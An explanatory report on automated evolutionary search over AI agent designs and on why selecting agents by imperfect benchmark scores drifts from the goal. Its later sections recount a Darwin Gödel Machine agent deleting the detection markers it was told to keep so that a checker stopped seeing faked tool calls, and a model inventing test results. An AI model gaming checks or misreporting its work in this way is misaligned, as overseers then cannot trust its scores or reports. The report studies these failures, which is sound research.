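# Goodhart effects and plateaus in evolutionary search over AI agent designs

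## What is evolutionary search over AI agent designs?

Evolutionary search over AI agent designs is an automated way to improve AI agents. A program stores a collection of agent designs, has a language model write modified versions of them, scores each version on test tasks, and uses the scores to choose which designs to modify next. Researchers have applied the method mostly to agents that write software, because a computer can check code by running it.

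An agent here means a language model and the software that lets it act on a task over many steps. A model alone only produces text. To fix a bug, it also needs software that opens files, runs commands, returns the output to the model and determines when the job is finished. Engineers call everything in the agent except the model's weights (the numbers set by training) the harness. It consists of prompts, tools, memory, control flow and code.

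Most of these searches freeze the model's weights and change only the harness, because retraining a large model costs far more than editing some Python files, and most developers use the strongest models through a paid interface that gives no access to the weights. Freezing the weights also makes results easier to interpret. If two agents run on the same model with the same settings and one solves more tasks, the difference comes from the harness or from chance.

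### The search loop

Each iteration of the search starts from a stored design, called the parent. The program examines tasks that the parent failed and looks for a cause. A language model then writes a change meant to remove that cause, and the changed design is called the child. The child attempts the test tasks and receives a score, usually the share it solves. This score is called its fitness in evolutionary computation. The program then decides whether to add the child to the archive, the collection from which later parents are drawn. A design's lineage is its chain of ancestors.

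Systems differ a good deal in how they carry out these steps. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) accepts a child only if it beats its parent on a small batch of tasks, while other systems keep nearly every child that still runs. Diagnosis also varies. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), earlier self-modifying agents based each edit on the log of one agent attempting one task, typically a recent failure. The paper's own system bases edits on controlled comparisons instead.

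The loop is older than language models. Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, altered and swapped random pieces of code in small programs and let the high scorers reproduce. Random edits usually break large programs, so the technique worked better on short ones. Models trained on code eased this difficulty because they can propose edits that run and address a stated problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) attributes this step to Evolution through Large Models, a project by Joel Lehman and colleagues that used such a model to generate mutations.

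The other root is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It is a theoretical program that keeps looking for a formal proof that some rewrite of its own code would raise its expected utility. When it finds a proof, it carries out the rewrite, as Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. It can even rewrite the proof-searching code this way, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out. Such proofs are not feasible for a real agent, because a testing tool that helps in one setup may confuse the agent in another, and nobody can derive in advance which will happen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with a benchmark test. A benchmark result only covers a few dozen sample tasks, whereas a proof would have concerned the utility itself,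 at least as someone had written it down.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a joint project of the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. Its main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects. The agent gets the code and a description of the problem and has to edit the code to fix it. Hidden tests check whether the edit works.

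DGM began its search with one deliberately simple agent. The agent ran on a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its tools were a command line and an editor that could only display or overwrite whole files. DGM then ran for 80 iterations and produced one new agent in each.

**Choosing a parent.** DGM draws parents at random from the archive, with odds that rise with an agent's score and fall with the number of working children it already has. For an agent with score α (between 0 and 1) and n working children, the weight is

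w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and the chance of selection is the agent's weight divided by the sum of all weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves 20%. After nine working children its weight has fallen to 0.05 and the two are roughly level. No agent's chance ever reaches zero, unless it has a perfect score and needs no more work.

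A separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses why the parent agent failed a task. It reads the agent's code, the log of the task, the edit the agent produced, the hidden tests and their results. It is instructed to suggest one improvement that would help on any software project. The agent never sees the hidden tests while it works on a task, but o1 does, so its advice could leak information about them into the redesign. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of solutions written to fit particular tests.

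**Writing the change.** The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary coding task, but the code it edits is a copy of its own. The edited copy is the child.

DGM scores each child agent in stages to save money. Running one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing all 80 children that way would have cost about $28,000. Each child first attempts 10 tasks, which mainly show whether it still works. Children that can still edit code attempt 50 more. Only a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for 200 in total.

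A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. About half of the children (51.3%) had this basic ability. A child does not have to beat its parent, because a later improvement may build on a change that lowers the score by a few points now. The lineage of the best final agent contains two such dips, at iterations 4 and 56.

Over the 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, mostly through sensible engineering changes. For example, the editor gained commands to show a range of lines and to replace a single string, and the agent began to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one. At the time, OpenHands solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. It was the best openly available human-designed agent with results checked by the benchmark's maintainers. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. Zhang and colleagues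 also ran DGM on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, tried the evolved agents on other models and tasks, and compared DGM with versions that lacked the archive or the self-improvement.

These percentages reflect the models available at the time. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) used a somewhat adapted version of DGM's released code as the starting agent for its own search. Before any evolution, this agent solved 75.0% and 81.7% of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two 2026 models. The comparison is rough because the task samples and some details of the agent differ, but the newer models appear to have added more than DGM's whole search did. DGM's result shows that a search over harnesses, starting from a very plain one, can greatly improve the performance of a fixed model.

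### The assumption that good coders make good self-modifiers

DGM uses the score to identify the best agent at the end and, during the search, to influence which agents write the next generation. The second use rests on an assumption that Zhang and colleagues state: a higher coding score means better coding ability, and hence a better ability to modify oneself. The argument is that modifying an agent's harness is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also do this better.

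Wang and colleagues tested this assumption. Using the trees of agents from finished searches, they measured how well each agent's score predicted the best result among its descendants. For DGM, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, with more weight given to agents with more test results. Squared, these correlations mean that an agent's own score accounts for roughly 8% to 15% of the variation in its best descendant's result. Some high-scoring agents had poor descendants, and some mediocre agents started the most productive lineages. Measurement error may partly explain the weak correlation, since scores from a handful of tasks are noisy and noise lowers any correlation. But that doesn't make the selection rule more reliable, because the search has to choose agents using those noisy scores.

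The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a potential parent by the pooled pass rate of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This measure correlated with the best descendant's result at 0.778 and 0.626, after the most directly overlapping results were removed from the calculation. Starting from the same agent at 40%, and with the same allowance of 800 task attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on the 60 tasks and DGM reached 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used far less computing time, 517 processor-hours against 1,231. The case that scores are a poor guide to self-improvement is therefore stronger than the case that judging parents by clade yields much better agents.

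Outside programming, the assumption isn't even intuitive. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hyperagents* that there is no obvious reason why an agent that gets better at writing poetry should get better at rewriting Python. They therefore let the search edit more of the system.

### What different searches may edit

The most useful way to compare these systems is by the range of edits they permit, since that range determines which improvements a search could find.

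GEPA edits only prompts. A model reads a record of what the agent did and written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages, then rewrites the prompt of one component at a time. *AFlow* (2024) searches over whole workflows, the arrangements of model calls and code that carry a task from start to finish. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of variants and concentrates effort on promising branches. Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), by Shengran Hu and colleagues, has one agent, the meta-agent, write other agents as programs. The meta-agent learns from the results of earlier attempts but never changes itself.

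DGM removes that division, since each agent modifies its own code. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), also from 2025, edits its own full codebase too, according to the survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). But the step that determines what a DGM agent should improve remains as its developers wrote it. In Hyperagents, the agent can rewrite that step too, because the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes are in one program, and the agent may rewrite any of it.

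| System | What the search may edit | What stays fixed besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompts | Tools, control flow, the search procedure |
| AFlow | Workflows | The search procedure |
| ADAS | Agent programs | The meta-agent that writes them |
| DGM | The agent's own code | The diagnosis step, parent selection, the archive rules |
| Hyperagents | The agent's own code and the procedure that proposes changes | Parent selection and evaluation, in the main experiments |

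Some systems don't fit neatly into these categories. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) extends GEPA's method beyond prompts to tool descriptions, skills and worked examples. It replaces the single score with task success, token cost and delay, and keeps every design that no other design matches or beats on all three. Live-SWE-Agent, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same family, changes its own tools while working on a task. SelfSearch is a borderline case of evolutionary search because no task scores guide it. Its agents may edit their entire repository, and each works from records of earlier attempts at self-modification.

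A larger space of edits contains more good designs, but also more ways to break an agent or raise its score by unintended means. Systems lower in the table do not necessarily find better agents. For example, Hyperagents' developers describe its gains on a coding benchmark as comparable to DGM's with the same model settings and number of iterations.

### Structural change and parameter tuning

Changes to a harness can be structural changes or parameter tuning. A structural change adds, removes or reconnects parts of a design. For example, DGM's best SWE-bench agent gained, at some point in its lineage, a function that rejects a finished edit if it is empty or touches only test files. Parameter tuning changes the value of a setting that the design already has, leaving its parts and their connections alone. The code modification that added the function also introduced a setting that caps retries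 at three, and raising that cap to five would be parameter tuning.

Prompt edits are hard to classify. GEPA's formal description treats prompts as parameters of a system whose control flow is constant, and by that standard rewriting a prompt is tuning. But a prompt can contain a procedure. In one question-answering system, GEPA started with a single line asking for a search query and ended with a page of instructions on how to work out which facts were still missing, which related entities to look for and what to leave out. The model now follows several steps instead of one, although no component has changed. Counting prompt edits as tuning is a defensible convention, but anyone comparing the two kinds of edit has to say which edits they count as tuning.

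The distinction matters because any fixed structure has a tuning ceiling, the best score that changes to its settings can reach. For example, a better prompt or more retries may help an agent that can only overwrite whole files, but eventually neither will improve its score further. A plateau is a stretch of search in which the best true performance does not improve. Reaching the tuning ceiling can cause a plateau, as can a weak model, a poor choice of parents or bad luck.

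### Goal, score and held-out score

The definition of a plateau refers to true performance, which no search observes directly, so this report distinguishes the intended goal from two scores. The intended goal is what the designers want, such as an agent that repairs software reliably. The score is the number the search uses to select designs, such as the share of 60 particular problems for which the agent's edit passes the tests. The held-out score is the result on tasks used only to check the outcome of the search. Both scores are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the goal.

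DGM's rise to 50.0% is a rise in the score in this strict sense, because it was measured on the same tasks that steered the search. GEPA splits its data into three sets of tasks. The first provides feedback for rewriting prompts, the second is used to choose which candidates survive and which one wins, and the third is used to test the winner. The second set cannot also serve as the final test, even though no prompt was written in response to its tasks, because the search has already picked the candidate that happened to do best on it. Hyperagents also reserves held-out tasks in every domain, and adds a validation set in the two domains where its developers thought overfitting more likely. Overfitting means improving on the search tasks in ways that do not carry over to other tasks, and a held-out score can expose it.

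Even a held-out score can measure something far from the goal, as one of the Hyperagents experiments shows. The agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. Agreement with the real decisions is easy to count, but the developers state that it does not measure whether the agent writes good reviews. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the early improvement consisted of learning to format answers correctly.

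Reward hacking means raising the score without serving the goal. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a side experiment in which a DGM agent beat a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test looked for. Held-out tasks offer little protection against reward hacking if the same flawed check scores them, because a trick that works during the search will usually work on those tasks too, and the search and held-out scores will rise together.

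## Why does selecting on an imperfect score pull a search away from its goal?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern with the better-known wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In agent search, the regularity is that agents with higher benchmark scores tend to do the real work better. The search uses this regularity for control when it selects the highest-scoring designs to build on.

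Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the regularity can break down.

The regressional variant comes from measurement error. A design reaches the top of a ranking partly through ability and partly through error in its favour, so its true value is usually lower than its score. An agent that passes 35 of 60 tasks may have been lucky on a few of them.

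In the extremal variant, selection favours candidates for which the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) describes this problem in solvers that language models wrote for a hard type of logic puzzle. A solver that looks fast on puzzles with up to about 100 variables may be very slow beyond 1,000, so a score based on small puzzles, which take less compute, can favour solvers that scale badly.

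In the causal variant, an action changes the score without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes grades without teaching the pupils anything more. Similarly, a DGM agent improved its score by removing the markers its test checked for.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. In agent search, this could be an agent that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then, so the search keeps it. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A search that instructs a model to raise a score creates a similar incentive.

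Real incidents often fit more than one of these descriptions. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent improving a system that sorts items into a hierarchy of clusters. The agent found that allowing more clusters always raised the coherence score, and it ended up with deep levels that contained single items, which made the hierarchy unusable. This failure is causal, since adding clusters raises the score whether or not the hierarchy improves. It is probably also extremal, since somewhat finer clusters may well have been useful up to a point. The developers added a limit on the number of levels and another metric, but in 15 runs no design met all three of their usability criteria.

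*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful and that regressional error doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters in practice. A winner's score may fall on new tasks simply because the winner was lucky, and anyone who counts this ordinary measurement error as a Goodhart effect will find one in every search.

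### How luck inflates the best score

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Write a design's score S as its true value T plus an error E. Suppose the errors average zero and are independent of the true values. Then the variance of the scores is Var(T) + Var(E). The best straight-line prediction of T from S has slope Cov(T, S) / Var(S), and because E is independent of T, Cov(T, S) is just Var(T). This gives

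expected T, given S = s: μ + k(s − μ), where k = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

and μ is the average true value. If T and E both follow normal distributions, the formula is exact. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this and show that it holds approximately when T is normal and E stays within a narrow range. The factor k is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Multiplying a design's apparent advantage by k gives its expected real advantage.

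For example, a search might produce 80 designs and test each on 60 independent tasks, with an average pass rate of 40%. The noise in each score then has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60), or about 6.3 percentage points. If the designs' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the variance is 40 for the noise and 9 for the true rates. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of √49 = 7 points, and k is 9/49, or about 0.18.

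The largest of 80 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring design therefore appears about 17 points better than average, at 57%. Its expected true advantage is 0.18 × 17, or about 3 points, which puts it at 43%. The truly best of the 80 designs would be at about 47%, but the scores don't identify it.

More testing helps this search more than more designs do:

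| Designs | Tasks per design | Winner's apparent advantage | Winner's expected true advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 17 points | 3 points |
| 800 | 60 | 22 points | 4 points |
| 80 | 240 | 11 points | 5 points |

The third row needs 19,200 task attempts, compared with 48,000 for the second, yet it yields a better design and a more accurate score. Extra candidates would help more if the true differences between designs were larger.

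*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it by shrinking each score towards the average. If every design has attempted the same number of tasks, shrinking changes the winner's reported value but not which design wins. If some designs have attempted more tasks than others, it can also change the winner. In the example population, a child that solves 6 of 10 tasks has an expected true pass rate of about 41%, while one that solves 30 of 60 has about 42%, so the second is the better choice despite its lower score. This matters for searches such as DGM, which test some agents on 10 tasks and others on 60 or 200.

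The calculation treats the designs as independent draws from one population, but in a real search children resemble their parents. It also assumes a single round of selection and known variances for the noise and the true values. The noise variance is easy to estimate from the number of tasks, but estimating the variance of true values takes repeated testing or a large held-out set.

### Shared tasks and repeated decisions

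The example also gave every design its own tasks, while most searches give all designs the same ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) handles this by splitting the error into a part that all candidates share and a part specific to each. If the 60 tasks happen to be easy, every score is too high. This shared error cannot change the ranking, but testing more designs on the same tasks doesn't average it away.

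If half of the noise variance in the example is shared, the best of the 80 designs appears about 13 points better than the average design, and its expected true advantage is about 4 points. The search then chooses slightly better, but all the scores are typically too high or too low together by 4 or 5 points. Half is a realistic share, based on Hu and Tang's experiments, in which Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions for classifying text and solving maths problems. Noise specific to a candidate accounted for 44% to 60% of the noise variance in its measured gain over the current instruction.

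Hu and Tang also checked whether the shrinkage formula works for language models. They scored every candidate on 600 extra tasks, used some of these as a mock selection set and treated scores on the rest as the true values. Across nine settings and mock sets of 8 to 256 tasks, the formula's predicted factor differed from the observed one by 0.064 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula shrank the scores too little where a few disastrous rewrites gave the true effects a long tail. With 16 tasks, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured advantage over its competitors was real.

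Picking the best of a batch by a noisy score is fairly safe, since the pick is worse than it looks but still better than a random one. But a rule that replaces the current design whenever a child scores higher can replace it with a worse one. If a change lowers the true pass rate by 6 points and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 6 points, the child will still outscore its parent about 16% of the time. In those cases, it will appear about 3 points better on average.

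*PACE* (2026) describes this rule as a form of multiple testing. Each comparison is another chance to mistake noise for progress, so an agent can keep changing itself even when no real improvement is available. Hu and Tang analyze an extreme case where every proposed change is equally harmful and each round uses fresh tasks. True performance then declines steadily while every accepted change looks like a gain. Their runs came close to that premise. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current version.

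Still, the predicted decline did not clearly appear in the runs that Hu and Tang planned in advance. In the setting where they expected it, the final instruction was 0.6 points worse than the first, which is within the margin of error, although its selection score had risen by 12.5 points. The decline may have been limited because these runs reused the same tasks in every round. An instruction selected partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and a later candidate must exceed that score to replace it. This effect, which Hu and Tang call lock-in, blocks some harmful changes and perhaps some good ones.

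### Extreme designs and heavy tails

Regressional error shrinks a search's gains. But performance on the goal falls as selection gets stricter only if, among the designs that selection favours, higher scores go with worse performance on the goal.

Selection cannot pull a search far from its goal if the score is close to the true value for every design the search could produce. If the score is never off by more than ε, the top-scoring design is at most 2ε worse than the truly best one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the proof. The truly best design scores at most ε below its true value, the top scorer scores at least as high as the best design, and the top scorer's true value is at most ε below its own score. For example, if ε is 3 points, the top scorer is at most 6 points worse than the best design.

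Developers can compare the score with the goal only on designs that already exist, and most of those are ordinary, while a search moves toward unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the score's error can grow on unusual designs. The score may be a simplification that was good enough within the observed range, like a straight line fitted to the start of a curve. Or the relationship between score and goal may change beyond some point. For example, tests written with human programmers' mistakes in mind may be accurate on ordinary code but much less accurate on code from agents selected for hundreds of rounds to pass them.

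The harm from selecting on an imperfect score depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models selection as accepting only designs whose score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and light-tailed, meaning roughly that the probability of an error falls very quickly with its size, as in a normal distribution, the average true value of the accepted designs keeps rising, without limit if true values have no upper limit. If the error is instead heavy-tailed and true values are lighter-tailed, that average falls back to the average of the unselected population. A very high score then almost always comes from one huge error, because huge errors are much more common than very high true values. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

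A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so its error has no heavy tail in the strict sense, but a rare exploit can have much the same effect. Suppose one in a thousand designs in the worked example's population contains a trick that yields a perfect score regardless of ability. Among designs that score above 50%, about 1% use the trick, and the group's true average is 2.4 points above the population's. Raising the threshold to 65% selects a worse group, in which about 85% of designs use the trick and the true advantage falls below 1 point.

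Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores they sampled mostly looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about learned judges of that kind, but it isn't evidence about the tests that score coding agents. Several of their theorems also assume that error is independent of true value, which they acknowledge seems not to hold in practice.

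Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. If both are normal, then under strict selection the goal rises by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points for each extra point of score. With c = 0 this is the factor k again. If the goal varies more than the error does, the expression is always positive, so stronger selection always helps. They call this benign Goodhart, because the correlation between score and goal among the top designs still fades to zero. A weak correlation among the best agents is therefore no proof that selection has stopped working.

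When the error varies more than the goal, the sign can flip, making high scorers worse than average. In the worked example, where a is 9 and b is 40, this happens when c falls below −9, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.47 between true value and error. It could happen if designs that cut corners gain more from flaws in the test than they lose in real ability.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the score is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which the score's error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal's value is lowest. As selection gets stricter, the goal's value falls towards its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so the effect in their example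 depends on how the error relates to the goal as well as on how heavy the tail is.

### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this rise and fall in a 2022 study of the reward models used to train chatbots. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its preferences as the true goal. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model against these proxies and tracked the scores from both the proxies and the large reward model.

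They used two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the model itself, step by step, so that it earns more reward. Under both methods the true score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. The curves fitted these formulas:

- Best-of-n: true score = d(α − βd)
- RL: true score = d(α − β log d)

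Here d measures how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The true score for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), after which more optimisation makes the answers worse. Larger proxies and more training data generally gave better results.

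The kind of regressional error described by the shrinkage formula cannot produce such a peak, because under that formula the expected true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mainly to extremal effects. They did not expect adversarial effects because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose.

These experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation and learned judges, whereas most searches over coding agents score candidates by running tests. The exact curves may not carry over, but the contrast between the two methods is still instructive. Best-of-n stays close to the original model because all n answers come from it, while RL builds each step on the previous one and can move much further from it. Evolutionary search is like RL in this respect, since each child starts from a parent that has already been through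 selection.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) later explained why a peak can appear even in very simple settings. It represents each policy (a rule for choosing actions) as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the goal each correspond to a direction in this space, and optimisation moves the point in the proxy's direction.

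As long as the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's direction is below 90 degrees, moving the point to raise the proxy also raises the goal at first. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it can't go straight on, so it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. This new direction may lower the goal, and so may each later turn at another face. In a large set of experiments on small artificial environments, the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

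The geometry is only an analogy for agent designs, which do not form a neat solid, but it is a plausible one. Early in a search, many changes, such as stopping an editor from overwriting whole files, raise both the score and real ability. Once the search has used these up or reached a limit such as the model's ability or a cost cap, the remaining ways to raise the score are more likely to move designs away from the goal.

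In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the score on the goal. Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

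Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal is constant. For any finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour, there are unhackable proxies that are neither identical to the goal nor constant. A search tests a finite number of agents, so the first result does not directly apply to it. But a benchmark would be unhackable only if it never ranked any two of those agents the wrong way round, which is unrealistic for a few dozen noisy tasks.

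Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict, and a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more lenient definition for proxies that correlate with the goal under some reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it to say that hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy is worse on the true goal than the reference policy. If the starting agent is the reference, a search would count as hacking only if it ended with a worse agent than it began with. A winner that looks 17 points better but is really 3 points better would not count.

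### What self-modification adds

A search that chooses among finished designs can only exploit scoring errors that already exist. Agents that rewrite code can also create new errors, because their code affects the measurement. Developers usually keep the scoring program out of the agents' reach. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to systems like DGM in which the search may edit both the agents and the automated graders that judge some of their work. Only the code that runs the scoring and coordinates the search is off limits. But even a scorer that agents can't edit relies on inputs such as logs, files or test results, which the agents often produce.

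A scoring error's effect on later generations depends on whether children inherit its cause. Luck in a test run is not inherited, so a child identical to its parent and tested on new tasks has an expected score equal to the parent's true value. A child does inherit a prompt that happens to suit the particular search tasks, and that prompt keeps raising scores while those tasks stay in use. A trick that exploits a flaw in the check is also inherited, and it can raise scores on any task that uses the same check.

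| Source of the extra points | Does the child inherit it? | Does it survive on new tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in one test run | No | No |
| A fit to the particular search tasks | Yes | No |
| A trick that fools the check | Yes | Yes, under the same check |

Selection therefore tends to remove luck over the generations, as long as agents are retested, and to accumulate the other two. DGM's formula for choosing parents gives a sense of how fast this happens. Suppose two agents both have a true pass rate of 43%, but one contains a trick that lifts its score to 57%. If they have equal numbers of children, DGM will pick the one with the trick about twice as often. Its descendants start with the same advantage. DGM's penalty for agents with many children slows the spread from any single parent, but each new child starts without a penalty.

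Selected agents also write the next round of changes. An agent that scored well by tailoring its code to the tests might also tailor its own redesign to them. This is speculative. In the DGM runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, an agent's score only weakly predicted its best descendant's result, and bad habits may be passed down as unreliably as ability is.

Iacob and colleagues argue that earlier systems were open to reward hacking because they kept the evaluation fixed for the whole search. A fixed evaluation gives a search plenty of time to find its flaws, but one that changes along with the agents could drift away from the goal with them. In their system, a new grader can replace the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers.

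### When does stronger selection still help?

Choosing the top scorer often still works. If the score's only flaw is independent noise of the same size for every design, the top scorer remains the best choice no matter how many designs are compared. The returns from adding designs diminish, as the step from 80 to 800 showed.

With other kinds of error, whether selection pulls the search away from its goal depends on whether the search can reach designs that score well for the wrong reasons. The 2ε bound rules out large losses if the error is small everywhere. In the normal model, a reversal can't happen if the goal varies more than the error. Neither condition is easy to verify for a real agent, but both suggest that selection is safest early, when designs still differ a lot in real ability and the search has had little time to find exploits.

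Stopping early can also mean missing further gains. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule that stops optimisation as soon as performance on the goal might begin to fall, given an upper limit on the angle between proxy and goal. The rule prevented a fall in all their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward on average, depending on the environment, because in most cases performance on the goal would have kept rising.

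Selecting on a crude proxy can still produce large improvements. In Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra's work on logic puzzles, one fixed formula extrapolated how much computation each solver would need for puzzles with 2,000 variables. The starting solver could handle most puzzles with up to 453 variables. Selection on the fixed formula raised this to 2,560 in one run, higher than any run in the same comparison that revised its scoring along the way. A second run with the same formula reached only 640. Two runs are too few to tell how much of that difference was chance.

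Luck can explain only part of the 30-point rise in DGM's score. Its best agent solved 50% of 200 tasks, and the noise in that score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If all 80 of DGM's agents had been equally good and had attempted all 200 tasks, the luckiest would have looked 8 or 9 points better than it was. Most of the rise must therefore have come from real improvement, a fit to those particular tasks, or flaws in the tests.

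## How have evolving agents raised their scores without doing the task better?

Evolutionary searches exploited flawed scores long before language models could write code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of experiments whose results surprised the people running them.

GenProg repairs faulty programs by mutating their code and breeding from the versions that score best. In one reported experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran. With nothing to compare against, the scoring function gave full marks to that program and the others.

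Charles Ofria was studying how small self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared. Ofria then randomised the inputs. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the programs evolved to perform them only some of the time, so some programs still passed the test by chance.

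In both experiments, mutations were random and selection kept whatever scored well, so there was no intent to cheat. Lehman and colleagues argue that a search is likely to find loopholes because exploiting one is often simpler than achieving the desired result. They chose their stories from 90 submissions, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often this happens.

### The faked tool calls in the Darwin Gödel Machine

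The best-documented case in agent search began as an attempt to fix a fault in the underlying model. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log that Zhang and colleagues print, the model wrote a realistic report of six tests passing in 0.001 seconds and added that this speed was to be expected, although no test had run. The invented report became part of the agent's working history, and according to Sakana AI, the agent later proceeded as if its changes had passed the tests.

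Zhang and colleagues targeted this problem in a separate DGM run. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that fakes tool calls on one task will probably fake them on others. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log without faked calls. If the log had none, the agent could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score, between 0 and 2, was the average over the three tasks.

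To detect faked tool calls, the agent's software wrote special text markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The agents had instructions not to change the markers. Zhang and colleagues also hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, because they had found that agents gamed the checks more often when they could see these functions. They don't report rates for this comparison.

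The 150-iteration run produced two promising agents, at nodes 96 and 114 of the archive. Node 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the records of tool use so that the software could better distinguish real calls from faked ones, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a faked call from the model's text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues consider this a partial but real solution. Deleting a faked result prevents it from misleading later steps, but it may also remove the text that the checker inspects, so the score could overstate how much less the model was faking.

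Node 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. The second replaced the markers in the log with a neater structured record, despite the instruction to leave them alone. Without the markers, the checker could no longer detect faked calls, so the score rose even though the change had not fixed the faking.

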